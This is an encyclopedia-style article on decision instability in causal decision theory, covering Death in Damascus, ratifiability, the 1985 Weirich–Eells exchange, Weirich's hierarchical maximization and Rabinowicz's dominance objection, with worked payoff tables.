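# Eells's criticism of Weirich on unstable decisions in causal decision theory

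## Death in Damascus and the problem it sets for causal decision theory

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's options by the results they would have, ignoring what an option merely indicates about things the agent cannot influence. Since it began in the 1970s, the theory has had trouble with what philosophers call decision instability, which arises when choosing any of the options gives the agent evidence that another would have been better. In 1985 Paul Weirich proposed a way for causal decision theory to deal with this problem, and Ellery Eells, a defender of the rival evidential theory, criticised the proposal in the same issue of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

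Newcomb's problem, which Weirich also uses to introduce the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, shows how evidential and causal decision theory differ. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Both theories evaluate an option by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Evidential expected utility weights each state of the world by its probability given that the agent chooses the option. If the predictor is right nine times in ten and utility is measured in dollars, taking one box scores 900,000 and taking both scores 101,000. Causal expected utility weights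 each state by how probable it would be if the agent took the option, leaving out evidence the option merely provides. The choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the weights are the same for both options, and taking both boxes scores 1,000 more whatever those weights are.

### The man and the appointment book

Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out this contrast in 1978 in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, one of the founding papers of causal decision theory. They argued for the causal quantity, but their paper also contains a story that poses a problem for it. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, quotes the passage in full. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says, "I'm coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at his door there. The man says he thought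 Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was for Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the tale back through Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* to versions from the ninth century or earlier.

Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book that gives a time and a city, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city they will be in at that time. The entries are made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. An entry for tomorrow already exists, and the man can do nothing to alter it. Because the predictions are so reliable, he takes being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that the entry is for Damascus, and being in Aleppo as strong evidence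 that it is for Aleppo.

Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death predicts correctly with probability 0.9 whichever city the man picks. Let *p* be the man's probability that the entry is for Damascus. Staying then has a causal expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), and leaving for Aleppo has one of 10*p*. Leaving is better when *p* is above one half, and staying is better when it is below.

That would be an ordinary problem if *p* were fixed, but the man's best evidence about the entry is his own conduct. If he is sure he will stay, *p* is 0.9, so staying is worth 1 and leaving 9. If he is sure he will leave, *p* is 0.1, so staying is worth 9 and leaving 1. More generally, if he gives probability *q* to his staying, *p* equals 0.1 + 0.8*q*, so staying is worth 9 − 8*q* and leaving 1 + 8*q*.

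Causal decision theory's advice depends on what the man already expects to do. Suppose he is fairly confident that he will stay, with *q* at 0.8. Staying is worth 2.6 and leaving 7.4, so he should leave. Once he decides to go, *q* falls close to 0. Staying is now worth nearly 9 and leaving little more than 1, so he should stay. If he then decides to stay, leaving looks better again. Armendt traces these same reversals. The two options tie, at 5 each, only when *q* is exactly one half. If he then becomes even slightly more confident that he will choose one city, the other looks better.

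Evidential decision theory has no such difficulty. Each option comes with a nine-in-ten chance of death, so each has an evidential expected utility of 1. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, says that on this theory there is no paradox, and the man is simply unlucky to face two equally bad alternatives.

### Ratifiable options

To state the difficulty exactly one needs a way of evaluating one option while supposing that the agent chooses another. The *EU of X given Y* is the causal expected utility of option X, computed with the beliefs the agent would have on supposing that Y is the choice. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives the formula. Where the states *K* lie outside the agent's influence, and an act together with a state settles the payoff,

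EU of X given Y = Σ P(*K* | Y) × utility of (X and *K*).

The supposition that Y is chosen changes the probabilities of the states. It does not change what X would bring about in each of them. In Death in Damascus there are four such values:

| | Supposing he stays | Supposing he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| EU of staying | 1 | 9 |
| EU of leaving | 9 | 1 |

An option X is *ratifiable* if, on the supposition that X is chosen, its causal expected utility (EU) is at least as great as that of any rival. In the table, this means comparing the entries within a column. Staying fails in the left column, where it has 1 and leaving has 9, and leaving fails in the right column by the same margin. A decision problem is *unstable* if no option is ratifiable. Evidential decision theory uses only the diagonal entries from top left to bottom right, both of which are 1 here, because, as Skyrms observes, the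 EU of an option given itself equals its evidential expected utility under the conditions just given.

Newcomb's problem differs under the same test because two-boxing has the higher value whichever option we suppose the agent takes. If we suppose the agent takes both boxes, taking both is worth 101,000 and taking one is worth 100,000. If we suppose the agent takes one, the values are 901,000 and 900,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable and one-boxing is not, so a causal decision theorist can accept the theory's advice without undermining it.

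According to Harper, a failure of ratifiability counts against an option because someone who commits to an unratifiable option thereby acquires evidence that the commitment is irrational. Skyrms proves that an act maximizes causal expected utility at the moment of choice if it remains ratifiable up to that moment and the agent's conditional probabilities change continuously. The proof uses the fact that once the agent is certain of performing an act, supposing the act adds nothing to what the agent believes. The man in Damascus has no act that remains ratifiable up to the moment of choice.

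Richard Jeffrey, the founder of modern evidential decision theory, introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He had accepted that two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem and wanted to reach that answer without building causation into the theory. In *Ratifiability and stability*, Rabinowicz describes Jeffrey's maxim as telling the agent to make decisions he can ratify once he has made them. Jeffrey defines a decision to perform an act as ratifiable if the act has the highest expected utility by the probabilities the agent expects to have "if he finally decided to perform that act". It is doubtful whether this keeps causation out. Skyrms points out that defining ratifiability in Jeffrey's framework requires first separating the agent's acts from the states the agent cannot influence, which takes causal judgment. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does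 not bring the evidential theory into line with the causal one in every case.

Weirich, in *Decision Instability* (1985), and Harper, in his 1986 paper, made two changes. They used causal expected utility throughout, and they supposed the act itself where Jeffrey had supposed the decision to perform it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the second change matters. A driver comes to a flooded section of highway. Driving through it may have high expected utility because it is the quickest way to the destination. But deciding to drive through it may have low expected utility because, for all the driver knows, the water is deep enough to swamp the car, and then the decision would not produce the act. Jeffrey evaluated the decision by the expected utility of the act, so his definition can approve a decision to drive through even when the car would not make it across.

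On the causal version, the agent both supposes and evaluates the act. Another way to close the gap is to evaluate decisions against rival decisions, as Brian Hedden recommended in 2012. Weirich had already argued in 1983 that an agent's options are best understood as the decisions the agent might make. The man in Damascus also faces a gap between deciding and arriving. Schwarz remarks in *Back to ratificationism?* that deciding on Aleppo means hiring a horse, packing and telling his friends, and that he may still never arrive. The usual statement of the problem assumes that he ends up where he decides to be, so Jeffrey's test and the causal test can be run on the same probabilities.

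The causal version also has two slightly different forms. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, defines a ratifiable option as one that would have maximum expected utility if the agent realized it. Harper defines it as one that, at the last moment for deliberation, has maximum expected utility on the condition that the agent realizes it. Weirich notes that the two definitions agree in the problems his paper discusses, including a version of Death in Damascus in which the man is certain that the prediction is accurate. In these problems, the decision maker knows at that last moment what every option would yield if any given option were realized.

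### Richter's challenge

Reed Richter used unstable problems to argue against causal decision theory in *Rationality Revisited* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 1984). The symmetrical version of Death in Damascus is a weak argument by itself, because if both cities are equally bad, a theory that cannot settle on either is arguably correct. The argument needs an asymmetry, such as the one in Harper's version, where the man has a small extra reason to stay, a chance to visit his mother. If the visit is worth 1 on the scale used above, staying has an evidential expected utility of 2 and leaving has 1, so evidential decision theory recommends staying. The causal comparison hardly changes. Supposing he stays, leaving is still far better, by 9 to 2, and supposing he leaves, staying is better by 10 to 1. Neither option is ratifiable, and the visit makes no difference to the causal verdict.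 Richter took this to show that the evidential theory is clearly superior.

A second example of Richter's makes the complaint much harder to shrug off. Two people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Schwarz (2008), in *Ah, sh, push it!*, states the payoffs in euros, and both people receive the same amount:

| | The other pushes | The other does not push |
|---|---|---|
| You push | 10 | 100 |
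| You do not push | 100 | −1,000 |

You expect the other person to do whatever you do. Schwarz strengthens this expectation by making the other person an atom-for-atom duplicate of you in a duplicate room, in a deterministic universe. If you both push, you gain 10, and if neither of you pushes, you lose 1,000. Nearly everyone would push, and so would an evidential decision theorist. But neither person influences the other, so causal decision theory evaluates each option using your probability *r* that the other will push. Pushing is worth 100 − 90*r*, and not pushing is worth 1,100*r* − 1,000, so not pushing is worth more once *r* exceeds about 0.924. Causal decision theory therefore recommends not pushing to an agent who is confident of pushing, and hence confident that the duplicate will push. If the agent follows this advice, both lose 1,000.

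In this case, one option is almost certain to come with a disaster if chosen, and the agent knows which, so we can't call the options equally good or equally bad. Andy Egan's 2007 cases are later examples of the same kind.

It is less clear that the example favours evidential decision theory. Schwarz offers a variant in which the other person need not be a copy of you but is ideally rational, and is certain that you are too. If pushing is the only rational option, you can be sure the other person will push, so you get 100 by not pushing and 10 by pushing. Evidential decision theory then also recommends not pushing, the supposedly irrational act.

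Some unstable problems also have an evidential answer that is hard to accept. In one of Schwarz's examples, you may open a black box or a white one. If a near-perfect predictor foresaw black, the black box contains two dollars and the white box a million. If the predictor foresaw white, the white box contains one dollar and the black box a thousand. Evidential decision theory recommends the black box, since two dollars are better than one. Yet when you choose it, you are almost certain that the white box contains a million dollars and that your choice did not put them there. Schwarz finds this as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He admits that this will not persuade those who favour one-boxing, but it gives two-boxers good reason to resist Richter's conclusion here.

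Weirich concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that instability shows causal decision theory needs generalizing but does not refute it. That seems fair, but the causal theorist still has to explain why one should push Richter's button. Ratifiability cannot explain this, since neither option is ratifiable.

Harper and Skyrms differ on what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable. Harper would let a chance device make the choice where one is available. If a problem still has no ratifiable option, he regards it as pathological and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no decision is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the option with the highest current expected utility, despite the regret. In Death in Damascus, that means going wherever the agent least expected to go. In Richter's example, an agent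 who starts out nearly certain of pushing would not push.

Another question is what an agent should do when several options are ratifiable. In a problem Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives a prize of 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and otherwise receives nothing. The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly. Both acts are ratifiable, since each is the better act on the supposition that the agent performs it. Yet if the agent begins with a probability of 0.9 that the demon predicted the first act, that act has a causal expected utility of 0.9 and the second only 0.2. Maximizing causal expected utility then leads the agent to choose the first act and receive 1, although the second is equally stable and would have come with a prize of 2.

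## The 1985 exchange between Weirich and Eells

Weirich's *Decision Instability* and Eells's reply, *Weirich on decision instability* (1985), take up fourteen pages of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. Later writers, including Weirich, report one argument and one proposal from Weirich's article and one objection from Eells's. This account relies on those reports, not on the articles themselves.

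### Knowing in advance what one will do

According to Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Weirich argued that people facing an unstable problem may generally know what they will do before they do it, without being irrational. But nobody facing such a problem can both have that knowledge and maximize causal expected utility, so causal decision theory faces a difficulty if that knowledge is permissible. Meacham finds the same argument in Richter's *Further Comments on Decision Instability* (1986). Meacham's account also fits PhilArchive's list of references in Weirich's article, which includes Richard Taylor's *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964).

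Death in Damascus shows why an agent sometimes cannot both know what he will do and be sure that he is maximizing expected utility. If the man is certain that he will go to one city, the other looks better. He can be sure of maximizing only if he gives each city a probability of one half, but then he does not know which one he will go to.

Skyrms later proved a general result of this kind. It concerns an agent who will receive some information, possibly useless, and then choose an act that maximizes causal expected utility. If the agent knows this, and knows which act each possible piece of information would lead to, then the agent already knows that the chosen act will be ratifiable. No agent can know all of this when no option is ratifiable. In Skyrms's example, a Mean Demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform, and the agent is certain that the prediction is right. The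 agent loses 50 by performing the first act if the demon predicted it, 100 by performing the second if the demon predicted that, and nothing otherwise. An agent who does not know how they would break a tie can still know that they will maximize, but only by giving the first act a probability of exactly two thirds, where each act has an expected loss of about 33.

A causal decision theorist can resist Weirich's argument by denying that the self-knowledge is permissible. Gibbard and Harper's remarks, which Meacham quotes, suggest this reply. Evidence that the man will end up in one city is equally evidence that he would survive in the other, so they attribute the oddity to the case rather than the theory. A difficulty with this reply is that people often do know what they are about to do. If the man knows from long experience that he never leaves home, he is sure to stay, and staying is then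 irrational according to the theory. Leaving would likewise be irrational if he had equally good grounds for being sure he would leave.

Meacham doubts that instability alone should worry a causal decision theorist, since the man still ends up in one city or the other. A variant inspired by Richter's 1986 paper is harder to accept. The man, tired, hungry and thirsty, is now halfway between the two cities and decides before each step which way to go. Either city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and Death's jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. As he walks toward Aleppo he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. If he follows causal decision theory, he goes back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city, even though he can foresee all of this.

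Meacham adds a chance, after every step, that the man involuntarily takes another step in a random direction. Being closer to Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there. Meacham uses this to answer the possible objection that a man who expects to turn around should not treat a step toward Aleppo as evidence that he will arrive there.

### The Shell Game

Weirich later described the 1985 proposal as a version of ratificationism suitable for causal decision theory. Ratificationism tells an agent to choose a ratifiable option, so it gives no advice in Death in Damascus. By 1986 Weirich thought it could also give the wrong advice when exactly one option is ratifiable.

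The example was the Shell Game, which Skyrms had presented in *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). The agent chooses among A, B and C and is certain that a predictor has foreseen the choice correctly. In Weirich's version the agent cannot leave the choice to a chance device. The payoffs are:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
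| Choose B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Choose C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Since the prediction is certain to be right, each column gives the values of the three options on the supposition that the agent chooses the predicted option. A has the highest value in its own column. In B's column, C has a higher value than B, at 100, and in C's column, B has a higher value than C, at 200. Only A is therefore ratifiable, but Weirich judges C to be the rational choice.

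Someone who chooses A is then certain that the other options would have paid nothing, and so has no reason to regret the choice, whereas someone who chooses C is certain that B would have paid 180 more. A causal decision theorist cannot easily dismiss this objection to C, because the same kind of objection counts against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer is certain that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more.

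In C's favor, the person who chooses C gets 20, while the person who chooses A gets 1. The complaint against C is that B looks better, but if the agent switches to B, C looks better again. Weirich reasons this way about Death in Damascus, where an unratifiable option can be rational because the option that looks better is also unratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing still looks better after the agent switches to it. One can therefore choose C in this case and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

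It is also hard to see how an agent would come to choose A. Supposing the agent chooses B or C, A would yield nothing. Given the payoffs, A has the highest causal expected utility only for an agent who is already about 98.7 percent sure that the predictor foresaw it. Skyrms has the agent start by giving each option a probability of one third, so A is worth a third of a unit, B 70 and C 40. The agent leans toward B, grows more confident that the predictor foresaw B, and then finds C better. Skyrms cites the game as a case where deliberation may fail to settle even though a ratifiable act exists. Weirich assumes an ideal agent who knows all a priori truths, and he regards equal starting probabilities in such an agent as a sign of irrational leanings toward A and B.

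If the agent could toss a fair coin between B and C, and the predictor could not foresee how it would land, the case for A would be even weaker. The toss is ratifiable if the agent, supposing that she chooses it, assigns probability two thirds to a prediction of B and one third to a prediction of C. B and C are then each worth about 73, and A is worth nothing. Harper's rule, which picks the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility at the last moment for deliberation, recommends the toss unless the agent is almost sure that the predictor foresaw A. Without the coin, the rule recommends A, which Weirich considers a mistake. Harper regards problems without such devices as pathological.

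### Eells's counterexample and Weirich's footnote

On page 477 of the reply, Eells described a decision problem similar to the Shell Game in which his intuition about the rational choice conflicted with the principle that Weirich defended in 1986. Under that principle, an agent first discards options that fail a test weaker than ratifiability, then ranks the rest by the expected utility each would have on the supposition that it is chosen. Weirich reports the objection in a footnote to the 1986 paper but does not give the payoffs or say which option Eells preferred. Eells may have favoured the counterpart of A, the only option that its chooser would not regret, but this is a reconstruction.

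It is also uncertain whether the principle was already in Weirich's 1985 article. Eells had a counterexample to it, which suggests that the article contained something like it, but Weirich called it a new rule in 1986. Rabinowicz (1989), in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, credits the weaker test to Weirich's papers of 1986 and 1988, although he also cites both 1985 articles and thanks both men for their comments. Most likely, the 1985 article contained an earlier ratificationist proposal, and Eells's example also counted against the rule that grew out of it. Meacham lists both Weirich's article and Eells's reply among the works that propose revising causal decision theory to avoid instability, so Eells may have offered an alternative as well as an objection, though Meacham does not describe one.

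Weirich answers the counterexample in one sentence: "intuitions like those in The Shell Game confirm the principle in that case." This could mean that Weirich had the same intuition about Eells's problem as about the Shell Game, in which case the two disagreed about what was rational. It could also mean that the Shell Game supports the principle even if Eells's problem does not. On that reading the answer is weak, because the principle is supposed to hold in every finite decision problem, so a single case where it gives the wrong choice would refute it. Weirich concedes that the intuitions are controversial but thinks they are widespread enough to make a rule that fits them interesting.

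The Shell Game would be limited support even if everyone agreed about it. Suppose choosing A yielded 19 instead of 1 when the predictor foresaw it. Weirich's principle would still select C, because 20 is more than 19. But the agent would gain only one unit over A by choosing C, which is certain to look 180 units worse than B once chosen. Someone could agree with Weirich about the original payoffs and prefer A with these, and Eells's problem may have differed from the Shell Game in a similar way. The principle therefore needs an argument that does not rest on intuitions about particular cases, and the 1986 paper also tries to supply one. In *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Weirich (1988) thanks Eells for correspondence on decision instability and cites his 1984 paper on deliberation, but does not list the 1985 reply in the references.

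### Where Eells stood

In the Shell Game, evidential decision theory also recommends C, at least when applied in the simplest way. The evidential expected utilities are then the payoffs for correctly predicted choices, which are 1, 10 and 20. If Eells's problem was like this, he was objecting to a verdict that his own theory seemed to share. But Eells did not apply the theory in the simplest way. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he argued that maximizing evidential expected utility, properly understood, gives the same prescriptions as causal decision theory, in Newcomb's problem and in general, which would mean that a theory of choice does not need causal notions.

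Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the argument with a decision about smoking. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, and simple evidential reasoning advises against it. Eells replied that the gene can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows what these are, the act provides no further evidence about the gene. Let *T* be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, *A* the act and *S* the state of the world, here whether the agent will get cancer. Then

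P(*S* | *A* and *T*) = P(*S* | *T*).

Philosophers say that *T* "screens off" the state from the act. An earlier version of the idea imagined a telltale tickle in the agent's finger that screened off the state, so *T* came to be called a *metatickle*. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows *T* gives the million dollars the same probability whichever option they consider, so taking both boxes has an evidential expected utility $1,000 higher than taking one.

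According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose according to them, and that decision theory should advise these agents too. Paul Horwich added that agents may know their beliefs and desires without knowing how these produce their choice. Someone who doubts that they choose by maximizing expected utility could still learn something about the prediction from their own choice.

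Eells responded in 1984 with an account of how deliberation could provide the missing knowledge. The agent calculates expected utilities, inclines toward an option, recalculates given that inclination, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that by then acts would no longer be evidence about anything they do not influence.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants Eells this result but argues that the defence still fails. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is some left. He also thinks he is so suggestible that he will go to buy popcorn if and only if the signal influences him. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none, while staying is bad if there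 is popcorn and so-so if there is none. He should stay, because he is nearly sure that there is none. But going would be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so it has the higher evidential expected utility. When he recalculates, his inclination to go counts as further evidence of popcorn, and he ends up nearly certain both that he is going and that there is popcorn. His act then gives him no further evidence about the popcorn, but he already falsely believes that there is some.

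This difficulty is not apparent in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is better whatever final probability the agent gives to the million. In the Popcorn Problem and Death in Damascus, the right choice depends on the agent's final probabilities. The better city in Death in Damascus, for instance, depends on what Death has written in the book.

Khan applies Simon Huttegger's more recent version of Eells's defence to Death in Damascus. In this model, the agent becomes more inclined toward whichever act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Meanwhile, the probabilities of a state given each act converge until they are equal. Khan gives survival a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for fleeing. Let *u* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and *v* the probability that Death is there if the agent flees. Staying is worth 10*u* and fleeing 9 − 10*v*, so staying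 is better exactly when *u* + *v* is greater than 0.9.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if *u* and *v* are the probabilities of the million given one-boxing and two-boxing, one-boxing is better only when *u* − *v* is greater than 0.001. Deliberation shrinks this difference to zero, so the agent always ends up two-boxing, as Huttegger found. In Death in Damascus, the outcome depends on *u* + *v*. If *u* and *v* move toward each other by equal amounts, which Khan considers the most plausible assumption, this sum never changes. An agent who starts with *u* at 0.01 and *v* at 0.99 has a sum of 1 and ends up certain of staying, while one who starts with a sum below 0.9 ends up certain of fleeing.

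Neither result matches causal decision theory. The simple form of the theory leaves the agent unable to settle, while James Joyce's version, which models deliberation, recommends a mixed strategy that gives fleeing a probability slightly below one half. The evidential agent would reach that mixed strategy by deliberating only if *u* and *v* moved by unequal amounts, and at just the right speed relative to the agent's changing inclination. Khan concludes that any such agreement looks forced. The finding depends on Huttegger's model and on using Joyce's version for comparison, but it counts against Eells's claim that the two theories agree in general. That claim is also hard to reconcile with Richter's case for evidential decision theory, which depends on the two theories differing in what they recommend in unstable problems.

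## Weirich's revised rule of 1986 and 1988 and the dominance objection

Weirich's 1986 rule was an alternative to one that Harper had just proposed. Harper's rule picks the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's current beliefs. When no ordinary option is ratifiable, it relies on mixed strategies, such as deciding by a coin toss.

Harper treats Death in Damascus as a game against Death in which dying has a utility of −100 and surviving has a utility of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose the city then has an expected utility of −50 wherever Death looks. Harper assumes that Death can foresee that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. If the man supposes that he will toss it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either city has no higher expected utility than the toss, and the toss is ratifiable.

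The same approach works for Richter's buttons. If you push with probability of about 0.924 and expect the other person to do the same, then pushing, not pushing and the mixture are each worth about 16.8. That is more than the 10 you would get if you both pushed, though there is about a 1 in 175 chance that neither of you pushes and you both lose 1,000.

Harper cites 1985 papers by Eells and Weirich in support of giving ratifiability priority over plain maximization. The citation is some reason to think that Eells preferred the ratifiable option in his own counterexample. Weirich no longer gave ratifiability this priority in 1986.

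### Weirich's objections to Harper

Weirich objects that an agent may be unable to randomize, because the world is deterministic, or may face a heavy penalty for doing so. Harper's partial answer is that a man without a coin in effect becomes a chance device if he deliberates until he is equally inclined to stay and to leave, and then chooses on a whim. But this helps only if Death cannot foresee the whim, and Weirich's predictor bases its predictions on the psychological state that causes the choice.

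Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that a ratifiable option always exists if randomizing carries no penalty and is not evidence of anything beyond what the options in the mixture are evidence of. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, the agent is not expected to take. A fair coin toss between the boxes is ratifiable. But if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees any randomizing, an agent who supposes that they will toss a coin prefers to take the red box, and an agent who supposes that they will take either box prefers the other. No option is then ratifiable, even though tossing the coin carries no penalty. Halpern also disputes Harper's view that cases without a ratifiable option are pathological, arguing that randomizing takes mental effort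 and that a penalty for it is therefore ordinary.

Weirich's other objection is that Harper's rule chooses among ratifiable options using the agent's beliefs at the last moment of deliberation, which are out of date once the agent decides, because the decision is itself new information. In the Nice Demon, where both acts are ratifiable, an agent who is nearly sure that the demon foresaw the act with the smaller prize will choose that act under Harper's rule. Weirich considers this a mistake, at least for an ideal agent who thinks instantaneously, but allows that the recommendation may be plausible for someone whose thinking takes time.

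A causal decision theorist might reply that the demon has already made its prediction. If the agent has good evidence that the demon predicted the choice of the smaller prize, choosing the other act will not change that prediction and will probably yield nothing. Weirich therefore has to explain why the agent may look beyond the current evidence about the prediction, and his account of what makes a choice optimal is meant to do this.

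### Good consequences and a good life

Weirich contrasts two accounts of an optimal choice. *Consequentialism*, which he associates with causal decision theory, holds everything before the choice fixed and compares what would follow from each option. Its goal is to make those consequences as good as possible. *Holism* starts from a point before the agent was disposed to choose either way and compares the whole course of events that would lead up to and follow each option. Its goal is to make the agent's entire life as good as possible.

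According to Weirich, consequentialism and holism each leave something out. In the Nice Demon, an agent disposed toward either act has been predicted to choose it, so that act has the best consequences. Consequentialism therefore endorses whichever act the agent is disposed toward, even though one combination of disposition and act yields twice as much as the other. Holism can take this difference into account, but it gives too little weight to what an option causes, as evidential decision theory does in Newcomb's problem.

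Weirich's compromise gives priority to good consequences. The agent first keeps the options that have the best consequences in the circumstances that would have led to them, then chooses from these the one that belongs to the best life. In some problems, no option passes the first test. Weirich then excuses an option if trying to improve on it is futile because the improvements lead back to where the agent started. For example, an agent who rejects staying in Damascus in favor of going to Aleppo then has the same reason to prefer Damascus again.

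The backtracking is less clearly defined than the rest of the account. Backtracking to the right point requires knowing which past facts depend on the agent's disposition in a way that affects how the options compare. Weirich says he has no full theory of this and discusses only cases where intuitions are fairly clear.

### Hierarchical maximization

Weirich turns this compromise into a rule for agents who are uncertain about the outcomes. Three definitions are needed:

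- There is a *path* from Y to X if one can get from Y to X by a series of steps, each to an option that is at least as good as the current one on the supposition that the agent chooses the current one. A step from V to W is thus allowed when the EU of W given V is at least the EU of V given V.
- Y *opposes* X if the EU of Y given X is greater than the EU of X given X, and there is no path from Y back to X.
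- X is *unopposed* if no option opposes it.

Under *hierarchical maximization*, the agent should choose, among the unopposed options, one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that it is chosen. In this second step, the supposition includes the earlier disposition that would have led to the choice. In 1988, Weirich calls the result a "backtracking expected utility" and acknowledges that using it takes him outside pure causal decision theory.

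Every ratifiable option is unopposed, because no other option looks better when the agent supposes that she chooses it. Some unopposed options are not ratifiable, so the rule can give advice in Death in Damascus. The rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing looks better if the agent supposes that she takes one box, and there is no path back, because one-boxing looks worse if she supposes that she takes both. Two-boxing therefore opposes one-boxing, and the rule discards one-boxing before its higher evidential expected utility can count.

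Weirich proves that every finite decision problem has an unopposed option. The proof can start with any option, X₁. If another option, X₂, opposes it, there is no path from X₂ to X₁. X₁ therefore cannot oppose X₂, because X₁ would have to look better from X₂, and that would be a path. If a third option, X₃, opposes X₂, there is no path from X₃ to X₂. There is also no path from X₃ to X₁, because adding the step from X₁ to X₂ would make it a path from X₃ to X₂. So neither X₁ nor X₂ opposes X₃. In the same way, no earlier option in the series opposes a later one. Since the options run out, the series must end with one that nothing opposes.

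The proof requires a finite number of options. If an agent could name any whole number and receive that many dollars, every choice would be opposed by a larger number.

### Three cases with a perfect predictor

If the agent is certain that the predictor is right, the EU of X given Y is simply what X pays when the predictor foresaw Y. The second step of the rule then compares the payoffs for correctly predicted choices. An uneven version of Death in Damascus can illustrate this:

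| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 2 | 10 |
| Choose B | 10 | 0 |

If the agent supposes that she will choose A, then A is worth 2 and B is worth 10; if she supposes that she will choose B, then A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. Neither option is ratifiable, but both are unopposed, because the incentive to switch from either one leads to the other and then back again. The rule picks A because A is worth 2 on the supposition that it is chosen, while B is worth 0 on the supposition that B is chosen. If the agent could also toss a fair coin for free to decide between them, and would give a prediction of A a probability of 5/9 on the supposition of tossing it, then A, B and the toss would each be worth about 5.6 on that supposition. Harper's and Weirich's rules would then both pick the toss.

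In the Nice Demon case, both acts are ratifiable and hence unopposed. The rule selects the act with the prize of 2, no matter how confident the agent was beforehand that the demon had predicted the other act. Weirich thinks a decision rule should identify the rational choice even for an agent who is certain she will choose irrationally, so strongly expecting to choose the smaller prize does not excuse choosing it.

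In the Shell Game, A is unopposed because it is ratifiable, and B and C are unopposed because each leads back to the other. C has the highest payoff when correctly predicted, at 20, so the rule picks C.

The rule also gives the answer that most people want in Richter's example with the duplicate. Pushing and not pushing are both unopposed, and pushing scores higher, at 10 compared with −1,000. The rule therefore lets causal decision theorists recommend pushing without using a chance device or giving up two-boxing.

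The rule does less well with Schwarz's black and white boxes, where the predictor leaves a million dollars in the white box if it foresaw black. Both boxes are unopposed, and the rule picks black because two dollars are more than one. Schwarz's complaint about evidential decision theory applies to this advice too. By the second step, the rule ignores how much better the other option looks, whereas some later theories compare these shortfalls and would favour white. In an unstable problem with two options and a perfect predictor, hierarchical maximization and evidential decision theory always agree, because both options are unopposed and only the payoffs for correct predictions count.

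### Rabinowicz's dominance objection

Rabinowicz argued in 1989 that Weirich's weaker test conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option if another is better in every state. The objection is serious for defenders of causal decision theory because dominance is a main argument for taking both boxes. The following payoffs illustrate the objection but are not from Rabinowicz's paper. The predictor is again certain to be right.

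| | Predictor foresaw D | Predictor foresaw P | Predictor foresaw O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose D | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Choose P | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose O | 0 | 2 | 5 |

D strictly dominates O, since its value is exactly one higher in every column. If only D and O are available, the problem resembles Newcomb's. D looks better than O if we suppose that the agent chooses O, and O does not look better than D if we suppose that the agent chooses D, so D opposes O and the rule picks D.

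With P available, a path leads from D back to O. If the agent supposes that she chooses D, P looks better, at 10 against 1. If she supposes that she chooses P, O looks better, at 2 against 1. D therefore no longer opposes O. P and D are also unopposed, because each can be reached from any option that looks better than it. The rule picks O, the dominated option, because the payoff for a correct prediction is 5 for O and only 1 for D and for P.

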